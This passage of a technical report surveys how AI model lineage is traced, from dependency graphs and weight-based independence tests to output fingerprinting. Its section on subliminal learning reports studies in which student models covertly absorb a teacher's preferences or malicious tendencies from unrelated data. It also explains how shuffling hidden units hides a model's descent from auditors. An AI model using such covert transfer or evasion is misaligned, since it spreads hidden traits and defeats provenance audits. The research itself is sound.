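Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same collection to trace the ability to handle images as well as text from parent models to their children. The data came from July 2025 and contained 3.02 million recorded links. Cebrian wanted to know whether models with this ability, called vision-language models, usually arise when someone adapts a text-only model. Cebrian identified these models by the task tag on each model's page, and the major families by patterns in model names.

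The main rates are based on a small share of the links. For each kind of adaptation, the table shows how many children of text-generation models had a vision-language tag.

| How the child was made | Parent-child pairs | Children with a vision-language tag | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22,928 | 50 | 0.218% |
| Merging | 11,594 | 12 | 0.104% |
| Quantizing | 10,487 | 14 | 0.133% |

Cebrian found 1,063 vision-language models with a recorded fine-tuning parent. The parent was also a vision-language model in 1,005 cases (94.5%) and a text-generation model in 50 (4.7%). Three parents accounted for 48.9% of the fine-tuning links between vision-language models, and one of them, the document-reading model Donut, accounted for 28.2%. Cebrian compares this to a founder effect, in which a few individuals start a new population and their traits become common in it. Of all the vision-language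 models in the data, about 60% had no recorded parent.

If Cebrian is right, an evaluator who watches a text-only precursor's routine descendants will get little warning that the family is about to acquire vision. The warning would come from the release of a new founder. In the families studied, the first vision-language model appeared between about one month (Gemma) and 26 months (GLM) after the first text model.

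Quantizing only reduces the precision of a model's weights and can't teach a text model to interpret images, so the 14 cases among quantized models are probably errors in the tags or the recorded parents. Similar errors could account for a fair number of the 50 fine-tuning cases, because the rate for quantized models isn't far below the rate for fine-tuned ones and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.080 to 0.224% for quantized models and 0.165 to 0.287% for fine-tuned ones).

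Missing parents could distort the picture in the other direction. Cebrian acknowledges that many vision-language models reuse a text model's weights, and that a new model looks like a founder if its developer doesn't record this. Suppose that of 100 vision-language models, 60 have no recorded parent, two have a text parent and 38 have another kind. Text models are then 2 of the 40 recorded parents, or 5%. If 15 of the 60 had also started from a text model, recording them would raise the share to 17 of 55, or 31%. The evidence that founders rarely come from text models is therefore weaker than the evidence that growth is concentrated after a founder appears.

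### Models that write, filter or grade training data

The base-model field leaves out models that only helped to prepare the training data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes ModSleuth, a program for finding such models in public documents. The paper calls a dependency direct if it affected the later model's training or weights, and indirect if it only influenced the developers' decisions, for example through a test that led them to prefer one data mix.

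Olmo 3 depends directly on other models in several ways. The file names in one of its training scripts show that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were sources of preference pairs, which train a model to favour one answer over another. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, from Alibaba, transformed some of the code in the training data. During reinforcement learning, another Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B, graded answers that could not be checked automatically.

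The influence of a model that helped filter training data can be harder to find. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, trained partly on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. A classifier trained on ratings by Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct selected the pages, but SmolLM3's model card names FineMath and not Llama. A model used as a filter or judge supplies no text of its own, so it doesn't fit the definition of a precursor by data, but without it the later model would have trained on different examples or received different rewards.

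ModSleuth runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It first collects a release's official reports, cards and code, and lists every mention of a model or dataset as written. It then matches them to specific releases as far as the evidence allows. "Olmo 3 32B", for instance, may refer to any of several models, so the program keeps the reference general until another document shows which one is meant. Next it rereads the sources and records each dependency with a supporting excerpt. It sends contradictions to an audit stage and, if necessary, to a person. Finally, it repeats the process for each model and dataset it finds.

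Adhikesaven and colleagues traced 409 ancestors of Olmo 3 Instruct, up to eight steps away. This figure includes datasets, and some of the links are indirect, so it is not a count of precursor models. Of the 481 verified links in the wider Olmo 3 graph, 209 concerned evaluation or methodology. Another 89 were direct links from models. Only four of these were inheritance of weights, and the other 85 were operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it. Across all four releases they examined, the researchers counted 350 links through such operations and 28 through weights.

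Nobody knows what share of the true dependencies ModSleuth finds. Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to build a complete list by hand, but gave up after many hours on a single model. They could show only that ModSleuth found more than the alternatives. It found 1,060 verified links, while the best general-purpose AI system given the same task in a single prompt found 314. Other Claude models verified the links, so they may have accepted some of Claude Code's mistakes.

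In the full graph, 30.5% of the links had support only in technical reports, 23.5% only in code and 7.3% only in Hugging Face cards. Someone who read only the cards would have missed at least 59.5% of the links.

Once these dependencies count, a family tree becomes a network, even if nobody has merged any models. ModSleuth recovered 9,112 links among 2,526 models and datasets, while a tree connecting that many would have 2,525. Some pairs have more than one link because the same model was used in several ways.

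Evaluators therefore can't assign a model a single generation number, because one route to an ancestor may take two steps and another five. They also can't assume that models from rival companies are independent. Qwen models contributed directly to the training of 167 models and datasets in the graph, so two developers who report similar gains may both have used Qwen's output. An evaluator would have to rule out a common source of data before attributing the similarity to convergence.

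Tests can also be part of the network. The Olmo 3 team took constraints for some training prompts from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, and also used IFEval to evaluate the model. Part of a higher score may therefore come from practice on that type of question, even if the test questions themselves didn't leak. If a successor reuses the same training data, its score may be high for the same reason.

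### What passes through a model's outputs

In ordinary distillation, the student learns something visible in the teacher's answers, such as how to work through a mathematics problem. Cloud, Le and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can also acquire traits that its training data doesn't appear to contain. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) summarises their simplest demonstration, in which a small student network learned from a teacher's outputs on material unrelated to digit classification. The student never saw a label for a digit, but it could afterwards classify digits well above chance.

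Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher on average. A simplified case shows why. Both models start at θ₀, and the teacher's own training has moved it by a small amount δ. Let J be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

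Δ = η Jᵀ J δ

and the overlap between its change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

Under this approximation, the overlap can't be negative, whatever the training data is about. If the two models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs also includes every other difference between them, so the result no longer follows. The proof therefore shows that a shared start is sufficient for hidden transfer under its assumptions, but not that it is necessary.

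Chat-1 and Chat-2 don't meet the condition, because Base-1 and Base-2 started from different random numbers. Chat-2 can still learn whatever is visible in Chat-1's answers. DeepSeek's R1 is closer to the theorem's case, because R1 and the models that supplied its training answers were all trained from V3-Base. But those models had trained for much longer than one small step, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the result for R1.

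Later researchers looked for the signal in language models. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* describes work which found that telling a model it loves owls makes it more likely to produce particular number tokens, such as "087". Even a list of numbers could therefore carry traces of the preference. Schrodi and colleagues located much of the effect in "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different biases would choose different next words. Students trained only on those tokens still acquired the trait, and leaving the tokens out weakened the transfer.

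*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) offers an explanation for why so few tokens matter. It measures how much a model's bias changed the probability of each token in 7,288 texts from a Qwen model with a preference for owls and 7,404 from one with a tendency towards malicious responses. On average, the five most affected tokens in a text accounted for 67% of the total effect for the owl preference and 71% for the malicious tendency.

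Removing a few tokens may not stop the transfer, though. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a score for how clearly the teacher's trait showed up in the student rose from 2.0 to 8.5 as the training set grew from 10,000 to 60,000 examples. When training skipped the first token in each example where the teacher differed from the original model, the score still rose from 1.1 to 7.1. A developer who checks a small sample of a teacher's output could therefore underestimate what a student will absorb from a large sample.

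The digit experiment involved an ability, but the traits in these language-model studies are preferences and ways of responding. The studies give good reason to check a student for its teacher's habits, but they are much weaker evidence that a student could acquire a complex skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, from unrelated text.

### Missing and wrong entries

An empty base-model field may mean that the developer trained the model from scratch or that nobody filled in the field. The publisher's name doesn't show where the weights came from either. *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B. NVIDIA made it by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had made from Alibaba's Qwen weights, so the lineage runs through three companies in two countries. The paper comes from Cisco and VAIL,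 which develop tools for detecting such relationships and have an interest in showing that labels are inadequate, but this example relies on published documentation rather than their tools.

Chang and colleagues use Google and Meta models as comparison groups because those models have no documented Qwen weights, but they don't claim that the models are independent of Qwen. Their definition of provenance is narrower than this report's definition of a precursor because it includes formal distillation but not training on another model's synthetic data alone. Two databases with different definitions could therefore list different parents for the same model without either being wrong by its own rules.

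Adhikesaven and colleagues report tracing some dependencies that the models' own developers did not know about. They therefore describe their graphs as a lower bound and warn against comparing totals between models, because a company that publishes little can appear to have few dependencies.

Even a detailed record may not match the training run. The Allen Institute for AI changed the public copy of one Olmo 3 dataset after training, replacing some documents with a note that it had removed them. Code can also leave a model's sources uncertain. DR Tulu, a research assistant model from the same institute, was trained partly on data made with a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Claude is therefore a likely source of that data, but the tool may have been run with a different model.

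Records have the largest gaps for proprietary models, because outsiders can't inspect the weights, data or training code. Disclosure rules may require a developer to reveal some of this, and anyone with access to the weights can compare them with those of a suspected parent. If the developer of a proprietary model doesn't say what it was built from, outsiders can examine only the model's outputs.

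## Testing whether one model descends from another

If a model's recorded parent is doubtful or missing, an evaluator can compare the model directly with a suspected parent. An evaluator who has both models' weights can look for similarities between them, but otherwise has to compare the models' answers. Unrelated models also resemble each other to some extent, so every test needs an estimate of how much similarity to expect without descent. The tests differ mainly in how they make this estimate.

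### The independence test

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, start by assuming that two models are unrelated and then measure how badly the weights fit that assumption. The assumption is the test's null hypothesis, which they write as

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

meaning that the two sets of weights are statistically independent. They treat only the random starting weights as a matter of chance. Two models that started from different random numbers therefore count as independent, even if both trained on the same data or one learned from the other's answers.

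Retraining the first model many times from new random numbers would show how much similarity to expect, but it would cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues found a substitute that needs no retraining. The inner layers of a language model contain thousands of hidden units, each of which does a small part of the layer's calculation. Swapping two units in a layer, together with all the weights that lead into and out of them, leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Because the starting weights were random, the training run was just as likely to produce the units in the new order. Statisticians call such a shuffled copy exchangeable with the original.

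Fine-tuning leaves the order of the units alone. If the second model descends from the first, its fifth unit still resembles the first model's fifth unit, and shuffling the first model destroys this match. The test has four steps:

1. The tester chooses a test statistic φ, a number that rises with the similarity of two models. One option is the distance between their weights with a minus sign in front.
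2. The tester computes φ for the actual pair.
3. The tester makes T randomly shuffled copies of the first model and computes φ between each copy and the second model.
4. The tester ranks the original among the copies. Apart from a rule for ties, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the original) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/100, or 0.01, which the tester gets if the original ranks above every copy. If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking of 100, so it ranks first by chance in 1% of cases. This holds for any training data and any test statistic. A poor statistic makes the test miss more real descendants but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

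To reach much smaller p-values without making millions of copies, Zhu and colleagues use a second kind of statistic. In each layer, they pair every hidden unit of one model with the most similar unit of the other, and measure how closely the pairing keeps the original order. Between independent models the pairing comes out in random order, so they can calculate the p-value with a formula. They then combine the layers by Fisher's method:

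X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

where L is the number of layers. For independent models, X follows a known distribution with an average of 2L. Small hints add up quickly. If each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, which is unremarkable on its own, X would be about 147 instead of the expected 64, and the combined p-value would be well below one in a million.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values, some too small for a computer's standard number format. One of the 21 is Llemma, a mathematics model built from the programming model Code Llama, which was itself built from Llama 2. The test still detected Llemma's descent from Llama 2 after another 750 billion tokens of training, 37.5% of the amount used for Llama 2 itself. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B,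 a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is not independent of Llama 2 70B.

Further training on the scale of Llemma's can change what a model is good at while leaving its origin easy to recognise. A positive test for descent therefore doesn't show that the parent's scores predict the child's.

### When the assumptions don't hold

These exact p-values are valid only in what Zhu and colleagues call the constrained setting, where the two models have the same architecture and the first model's training treats all hidden units alike. Standard training methods do this, but a method that set each unit's learning rate by its position wouldn't. The second model's training doesn't have to meet this condition, so a developer can test a stranger's model against its own without risking extra false alarms. However, the stranger can easily hide a real connection by shuffling the hidden units after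 fine-tuning. The shuffled model works as before, but the test no longer finds a match.

For the unconstrained setting, Zhu and colleagues make no assumptions about training and allow different architectures. Many language models have layers in which each hidden unit makes two calculations, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies the results. Anyone who shuffles the gate weights has to shuffle the up weights in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The researchers therefore pair the units of the two models twice, once by gate results and once by up results, and check whether the pairings agree. If the models are related, the pairings should agree no matter how someone has shuffled the units.

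The researchers can't prove that this second test gives exact p-values. But on 141 unrelated pairs, its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, while all the related pairs scored close to zero. The test still worked after they retrained one of these inner blocks from scratch. Because it can compare single layers, they could work out which Llama 3.1 8B layers Meta had cut down to start the smaller Llama 3.2 models. An evaluator who saw only the names might assume the smaller models were trained separately.

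Zhu and colleagues also tested for false alarms under difficult conditions. They trained two models with the OLMo architecture on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. At four checkpoints, the unconstrained test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027. An evaluator using the usual threshold of 0.05 would have wrongly declared the models related at the last checkpoint. True descendants have such low p-values that an evaluator can set the threshold at one in a million and still detect nearly all of them.

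### Fingerprints from the weight matrices

The independence test gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) also try to grade how closely two models are related. They distinguish pairs with independent origins, pairs from the same series, and pairs that share a base model. Models in the same series, such as the versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, share a training pipeline but differ in size.

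A model stores its weights in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Mathematicians can break any matrix W down into a set of directions, each with a strength σᵢ called a singular value. Chen and colleagues' first fingerprint, Trace, uses only the strengths:

t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

The Frobenius norm of a weight matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so it measures the overall size of the matrix. Chen and colleagues calculate it for every layer, which gives a curve of how the size rises and falls from the first layer to the last. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curve to the same length as the other's. The Trace score is the correlation between the two models' curves, averaged over seven kinds of matrix.

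| Relationship | Pairs | Average Trace score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent origin | 27 | 0.311 | 0.032 to 0.622 |
| Same series | 10 | 0.650 | 0.451 to 0.930 |
| Shared base | 20 | above 0.99 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

Trace separates models with a shared base from all the others without error. It is much less reliable at separating same-series pairs from independent pairs. If an evaluator picks one of each at random, the same-series pair has the higher score 85% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B come from different companies but scored 0.62, while Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B scored only 0.45. Adding a little random noise to the weights can also sharply lower a same-series score. For two sizes of Google's Gemma, the score fell from 0.617 to 0.029. A middling Trace score is therefore weak evidence of any relationship.

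Their second fingerprint, subspace alignment, is for models with a shared base, which Trace can't tell apart. It compares the 256 strongest directions in each matrix and concentrates on those that have turned furthest from their original position. A score of 1 means none has turned. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, its alignment with the original was 0.976 with 5,200 examples and 0.889 with 52,000. But quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to four bits reduced the alignment to 0.357 without any new training, so a low score shows that the weights have changed a lot but not necessarily that the model has learned a lot.

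Chen and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model that started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its Trace score against that base model was 0.999 and its subspace alignment was 0.401, which confirms that it descends from the base. They didn't compare it with its teacher, R1.

### modelDNA and the danger of a bare number

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) combines several such signals in a public tool. For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of sampled weights instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It selects positions by layer, matrix type and size, so it samples models of the same shape at the same positions.

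The tool compares the models' sampled weights, their largest singular values, the spread of the weights in each layer, and the small lists of numbers that scale or shift a layer's signals. A formula turns these similarities into a probability. At 0.90 or above, the tool reports a relationship, and between 0.50 and 0.90 it marks the case as unresolved. If one measurement isn't available, the tool substitutes the average for unrelated pairs so the gap doesn't count as evidence for or against descent.

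Bin Adil and Aamir print the typical scores of unrelated models beside each result because of a dispute in 2025. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the layer-by-layer spread of weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and said unrelated pairs scored about 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen. Chen and colleagues later ran a version of the same measure on their 27 independent pairs, and five scored above 0.927, including Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B at 0.956. The original figure is therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared, though this result doesn't settle where Pangu came from.

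Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on public models whose publishers had documented the parent. The tool picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 scored models, and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. They acknowledge that the sample is small. Even if the 107 pairs are treated as independent trials, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.8% (at 95% confidence). They also left out two cases that they expected to fail. The tool found no match for one of these, SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48.

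### Taking a merged model apart

A merged model resembles several candidates at once. Bin Adil and Aamir use their samples to estimate how much each parent contributed. Most merging methods take a weighted average of the parents' weights at each position, or something close to it. The samples come from the same positions in every model, so the merged model's sample y should be the same average of the parents' samples x₁, x₂ and so on:

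y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

The program looks for the shares α that leave the smallest squared error. This fails in practice without the condition that the shares add up to 1. Parents fine-tuned from the same base have almost identical weights, so very different sets of shares fit about equally well. The condition makes it possible to subtract the base model's sample, x₀, from all the others:

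y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Only the changes made by fine-tuning are left, and these usually differ a great deal between training runs.

Suppose the developer of the example family merges Chat-1 and Code-1. At two sampled positions, Base-1 has the weights 10 and 10, Chat-1 has 12 and 10, Code-1 has 10 and 14, and the merged model has 11 and 12. Subtracting Base-1's weights leaves changes of 2 and 0 for Chat-1, 0 and 4 for Code-1, and 1 and 2 for the merged model. The merged model therefore contains half of each parent's changes. A real calculation uses about 500,000 sampled weights for each type of matrix.

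Adding a candidate parent always improves the fit a little, even if the model isn't a merge. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore measure how much adding the other candidates reduces the error left by the best single parent. The reduction is close to 100% for an exact merge, around 40% for a merge that was fine-tuned afterwards, and around 25% for an ordinary fine-tuned sibling. They call a model a merge only if the reduction is at least 30%.

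They checked the method on merged models with published recipes. The creator of NeuralPipe-7B had mixed two parents in proportions that varied by layer, and the recovered proportions for the attention weights had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones. Monarch-7B has three parents with published shares of 36, 34 and 30%. The program recovered shares of 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1%, but it labelled the result ambiguous because the error fell by only 21.9%, which was not enough evidence that there had been a merge at all.

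The answer also depends on which models are on the list of candidates. When the list for AlphaMonarch-7B included its parent, Monarch-7B, the program assigned the whole share to that parent. When Monarch-7B was missing, the program spread the shares over more distant ancestors and gave one grandparent 44%. An evaluator who read those shares as merge proportions would wrongly conclude that AlphaMonarch-7B was made by merging those ancestors.

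### Comparing answers with those of control models

Without the weights, a tester can still ask both models the same questions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this with short random pieces of text. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because almost any model would continue it with "be". Each model supplies only the next token, and the agreement rate between a suspected parent f and a child g is

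μ = (number of prompts on which f and g give the same token) / (number of prompts)

No fixed level of agreement, μ, proves descent. A lightly fine-tuned child may agree with its parent on most prompts and a heavily fine-tuned one on far fewer, while unrelated models also agree on some. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also compare the child with control models, which are unrelated to it but similar to the suspected parent in domain and purpose. The child's agreement with these models shows how much similarity arises without descent.

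The test is positive only if the child agrees with the suspected parent more often than with each control model, by a statistically significant margin in every comparison. Suppose Code-1 gives the same token as Base-1 on 600 of 1,000 prompts and matches the most similar control on 400. The difference is about nine times the standard error, which chance would very rarely produce. If the figures were 420 and 400, the difference would be smaller than one standard error and the test would be negative.

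All of the comparisons in this test have to succeed, so adding a control makes a false match less likely. Trying many possible parents for the same child makes one more likely. With 20 unrelated candidates and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false match is 64% if the errors are independent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates, which gives 0.25% for each.

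Badly chosen controls can cause false negatives or false positives. If the tester used Chat-1, which also descends from Base-1, as a control when testing whether Code-1 descends from Base-1, Code-1 might agree with Chat-1 almost as often as with Base-1, and the test would miss a real descent. If all the controls came from very different training data, Base-1 could agree with Code-1 more often than the controls do merely because the two had similar training data, even if Code-1 did not descend from it. Nikolić and colleagues name similar training data as a possible cause of false positives.

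The method was tested on more than 600 models from Hugging Face with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. It found 80 to 90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95% of the pairs it flagged were correct. These results assume that the child's developer wasn't trying to evade the test.

### Stemma's shared mistakes

Chat models normally receive a question inside a fixed wrapper that marks who is speaking and often adds a general instruction, while base models receive plain text. The wrapper alone may change the next token, even if two models are close relatives. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by comparing the models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

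Scholars who reconstruct how a text was copied from manuscript to manuscript pay most attention to unusual readings, since two scribes are unlikely to have introduced the same one independently. Zhang and colleagues, who named their method after this work, look for wrong answers that a parent model gives consistently and unrelated models rarely give. They start with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and put each question to the suspected parent four times, with the options in a different order each time. A question qualifies if the model chooses the same wrong option in more than half of the orders and prefers it by a good margin, and if an unrelated model mostly chooses something else. The best 40 questions form the fingerprint. The suspected child then answers them in all four orders, and its score is the share of its 160 answers that match the parent's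 mistakes.

The choice of questions makes a large difference. On 40 random questions, the fine-tuned chat version of Qwen2.5-7B chose the same answer as its base model 32 times, and Qwen3-1.7B, which counts as unrelated, matched that base model 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the chat version matched it 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B matched it 10 times, the number expected from guessing among four options.

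The main benchmark has seven families of eight models each. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 models with all the others, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. They also reran the next-token comparison from Model Provenance Testing. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The detection rates are measured with false alarms limited to at most 1% of unrelated pairs.

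| Method | Ranking, usual wrappers | Detected, usual wrappers | Ranking, plain text | Detected, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement | 55.6% | 19.4% | 98.8% | 81.6% |
| Stemma | 96.7% | 87.8% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

Next-token agreement works very well when both models receive plain text, but almost fails when one gets a wrapper. The rerun used only the agreement rate, without the comparison against control models, so it isn't a full test of Nikolić and colleagues' method. Stemma's performance hardly changed between the two conditions. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed how the chat models were used, for example by telling them to play Stephen Hawking or by adding retrieved documents to the question, and Stemma still detected 93.5% of the related pairs.

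Besides the seven base models and their seven official chat versions, the benchmark contains 10 fine-tuned models, 12 adapters, seven merges, seven quantized copies and six distilled models. Zhang and colleagues report results by type of parent but not by type of child. Stemma detected 91.8% of the related pairs when the suspected parent was a base model, missing four of 49, and 85.7% when it was a chat model. Six of the 49 pairs with a base-model parent involved a distilled model, so Stemma must have recognised at least two of those six, but the published totals don't show whether it recognised the rest.

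Those distilled models wouldn't show whether Stemma can identify a teacher anyway. Each started from the weights of its family's base model and was then trained on another model's answers. One is a Mistral model whose teacher, according to its name, was a Qwen-based DeepSeek model. The benchmark counts it as related to Mistral and unrelated to Qwen. This is reasonable for a test of inherited weights, but under this report's definition the teacher would be a precursor by data.

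### How much a positive result is worth

A test's error rates don't directly give the probability that a flagged pair is parent and child. That also depends on how likely descent was before the test. Suppose a test detects 90% of true children and wrongly flags 5% of other models. A positive result is then 18 times as likely for a true child as for another model, and

odds of descent after a positive result = odds before × 0.90 / 0.05

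If the evaluator already had good reason for suspicion, as in a licence dispute over a single suspect, and put the probability at one half, a positive result raises the odds from 1:1 to 18:1 and the probability to about 95%. If the evaluator is searching a large repository in which one pair in 1,000 is parent and child, the same result raises the probability to only 1.8%. Among 100,000 such pairs, the test finds 90 of the 100 true ones but also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900.

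The share of correct flags in a benchmark, such as Nikolić and colleagues' 90 to 95%, therefore applies only where true pairs are about as common as in that benchmark. With Stemma's 87.8% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, a pair flagged in the repository search would have about an 8% chance of being a true pair. modelDNA raised no false alarms in its tests, but if its true false-alarm rate were 2.8%, only about 3.5% of the pairs it flagged would be correct, even if it detected every true pair.

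Exact p-values are most useful in this kind of search. With a p-value threshold of one in a million, the independence test should produce about 0.1 false alarms on average among the 99,900 unrelated pairs, if its assumptions hold. An evaluator could use a quick test to narrow down the candidates and then run the independence test on those whose weights are available. Following one output test with another is less effective. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, a second positive result from a test with the same 90% and 5% rates would raise the probability from 1.8% to about 24%. But the same overlap in training data could easily mislead both tests.

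Negative results also need careful interpretation. If the probability that the model is a child was one half before this test, it is still almost 10% after a negative result.

### What the tests find in the example family, and what they miss

The table shows what an evaluator with full access to the example family should expect.

| Pair | Actual relationship | Comparing weights | Comparing answers |
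|---|---|---|---|
| Base-1 and Code-1 | Parent and child | Related | Probably related |
| Chat-1 and Code-1 | Siblings | Related | Probably related |
| Base-2 and Chat-2 | Parent and child | Related | Probably related |
| Base-1 and Base-2 | Precursor by recipe | Independent | Probably unrelated |
| Chat-1 and Chat-2 | Precursor by data | Independent | Uncertain |

The second row could mislead anyone looking for precursors. A strong positive result for Chat-1 and Code-1 shows that they are related, but neither is the other's parent. Zhang and colleagues count siblings as related in their benchmark, and the independence test also gives a small p-value for siblings. An evaluator needs additional methods to find out which model came from which.

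The tests can't establish descent by recipe. Meta's first Llama and Llama 2, successive generations from one company, are a real counterpart to Base-1 and Base-2. Zhu and colleagues' tests on them gave p-values of 0.60 and 0.25, which are no sign of shared starting weights. Trace comes closest to detecting a common recipe, because it often gives models from one series higher scores. But when Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 models, which share a company but differ in architecture and training data, the four pairs scored between 0.310 and 0.588, well within the range of models from unrelated companies. Output tests may also be designed to ignore a shared recipe. Stemma's benchmark deliberately includes three Qwen families with similar recipes and counts any match between them as a false alarm.

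Chat-1 and Chat-2 are the hardest case, because Chat-2 learned from Chat-1's answers and may have picked up some of its mistakes. Those mistakes could produce a positive result on an output test, but neither of the two output studies measured how often a student matches a teacher whose weights it doesn't share. Either a positive or a negative result would therefore be hard to interpret.

If the developer keeps the whole family's weights secret, outsiders can't run any of the weight tests. Stemma works with a closed child but needs the suspected parent's token probabilities to select its questions, so outsiders can't use it if the developer withholds those too. Model Provenance Testing needs only the models' output tokens, and a tester can find a model's most likely token by sending the same prompt repeatedly. But the provider may put a wrapper around every prompt, and next-token agreement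 did little better than guessing when wrappers differed. The benchmarks for both methods include only public models with at most 14 billion weights, so the measured error rates may not apply to the large closed models that evaluators most want to trace. An auditor with confidential access to the weights could run the independence test and publish only the p-value.

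## Reconstructing a family tree and the direction of descent

A test may show that Base-1 and Code-1 are related without showing whether either descended from the other. Similarity is symmetric, so the score could be the same if Code-1 descended from Base-1, if Base-1 descended from Code-1, or if both descended from a third model that nobody tested. Base-1 is a precursor of Code-1 only in the first case.

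Researchers can learn more by comparing many models at once, since the distances between them show which models group together and where an untested ancestor might fit. To tell which models descend from which, researchers also need to know where the tree starts or find a property that changes in only one direction as developers train a model further.

### PhyloLM and its genetic analogy

Geneticists compare two populations by measuring how common each allele, or variant of a gene, is in each population. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) applies the same method to language models. It treats a model as a population, a context (a short text for the model to continue) as a gene, and a continuation as an allele. A model that continues the same context in several ways is like a population with several alleles of the same gene.

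Yax and colleagues made the contexts by taking lines from a collection of mathematical web pages and a collection of program code, and cutting each line off at a random point between the 20th and 100th character. Each model continued 128 contexts 32 times each, which takes 4,096 short queries per model. With too few repetitions, two models rarely happen to produce the same continuation, so all models look unrelated.

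They record only the first four characters of each continuation. Models divide words into tokens differently, so one might produce "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" and "den". Comparing characters avoids counting this as a difference. The similarity of models A and B is then

S(A, B) = Σ P_A(a|g) P_B(a|g) / √(Σ P_A(a|g)² × Σ P_B(a|g)²)

where P_A(a|g) is the share of model A's attempts at context g that gave continuation a, and each sum covers all contexts and continuations. The distance is D = −log S.

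Suppose one context has two possible continuations. Model A produces the first in 75% of attempts and the second in 25%, and model B does the reverse. The numerator is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the denominator is 0.625, so S is 0.6 and D is about 0.51. If both models produced the continuations at the same rates, S would be 1 and D would be 0. Swapping A and B doesn't change S or D.

### Neighbour joining by hand

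Yax and colleagues build their trees by neighbour joining, a standard method in genetics. The table gives invented distances for four models of the example family. Base-1 is missing, as it would be if the developer had never released it.

| | Chat-1 | Code-1 | Base-2 | Chat-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Code-1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Base-2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Chat-2 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

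The closest pair is Chat-1 and Base-2, although neither descends from the other. Chat-1's true sibling, Code-1, is further away because its special training changed it a great deal. Neighbour joining corrects for this by taking into account how far each model is from all the others. For n models it calculates

Q(A, B) = (n − 2) × D(A, B) − r(A) − r(B)

where r is the sum of a model's distances to the others, and it joins the pair with the lowest Q. The sums are 13 for Chat-1, 19 for Code-1, 11 for Base-2 and 19 for Chat-2. For Chat-1 and Code-1, Q is 2 × 5 − 13 − 19 = −22. Base-2 and Chat-2 also have −22, and the other four pairs have −20. The method can start with either of the two lowest pairs and will get the same tree.

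Suppose it starts with Chat-1 and Code-1, which it connects at a new junction. The length of Chat-1's branch is half the distance between the two models, adjusted for the difference between their sums: 5/2 + (13 − 19)/4 = 1. Code-1's branch gets the remaining 4. The distance from the junction to any other model X is

(D(Chat-1, X) + D(Code-1, X) − D(Chat-1, Code-1)) / 2

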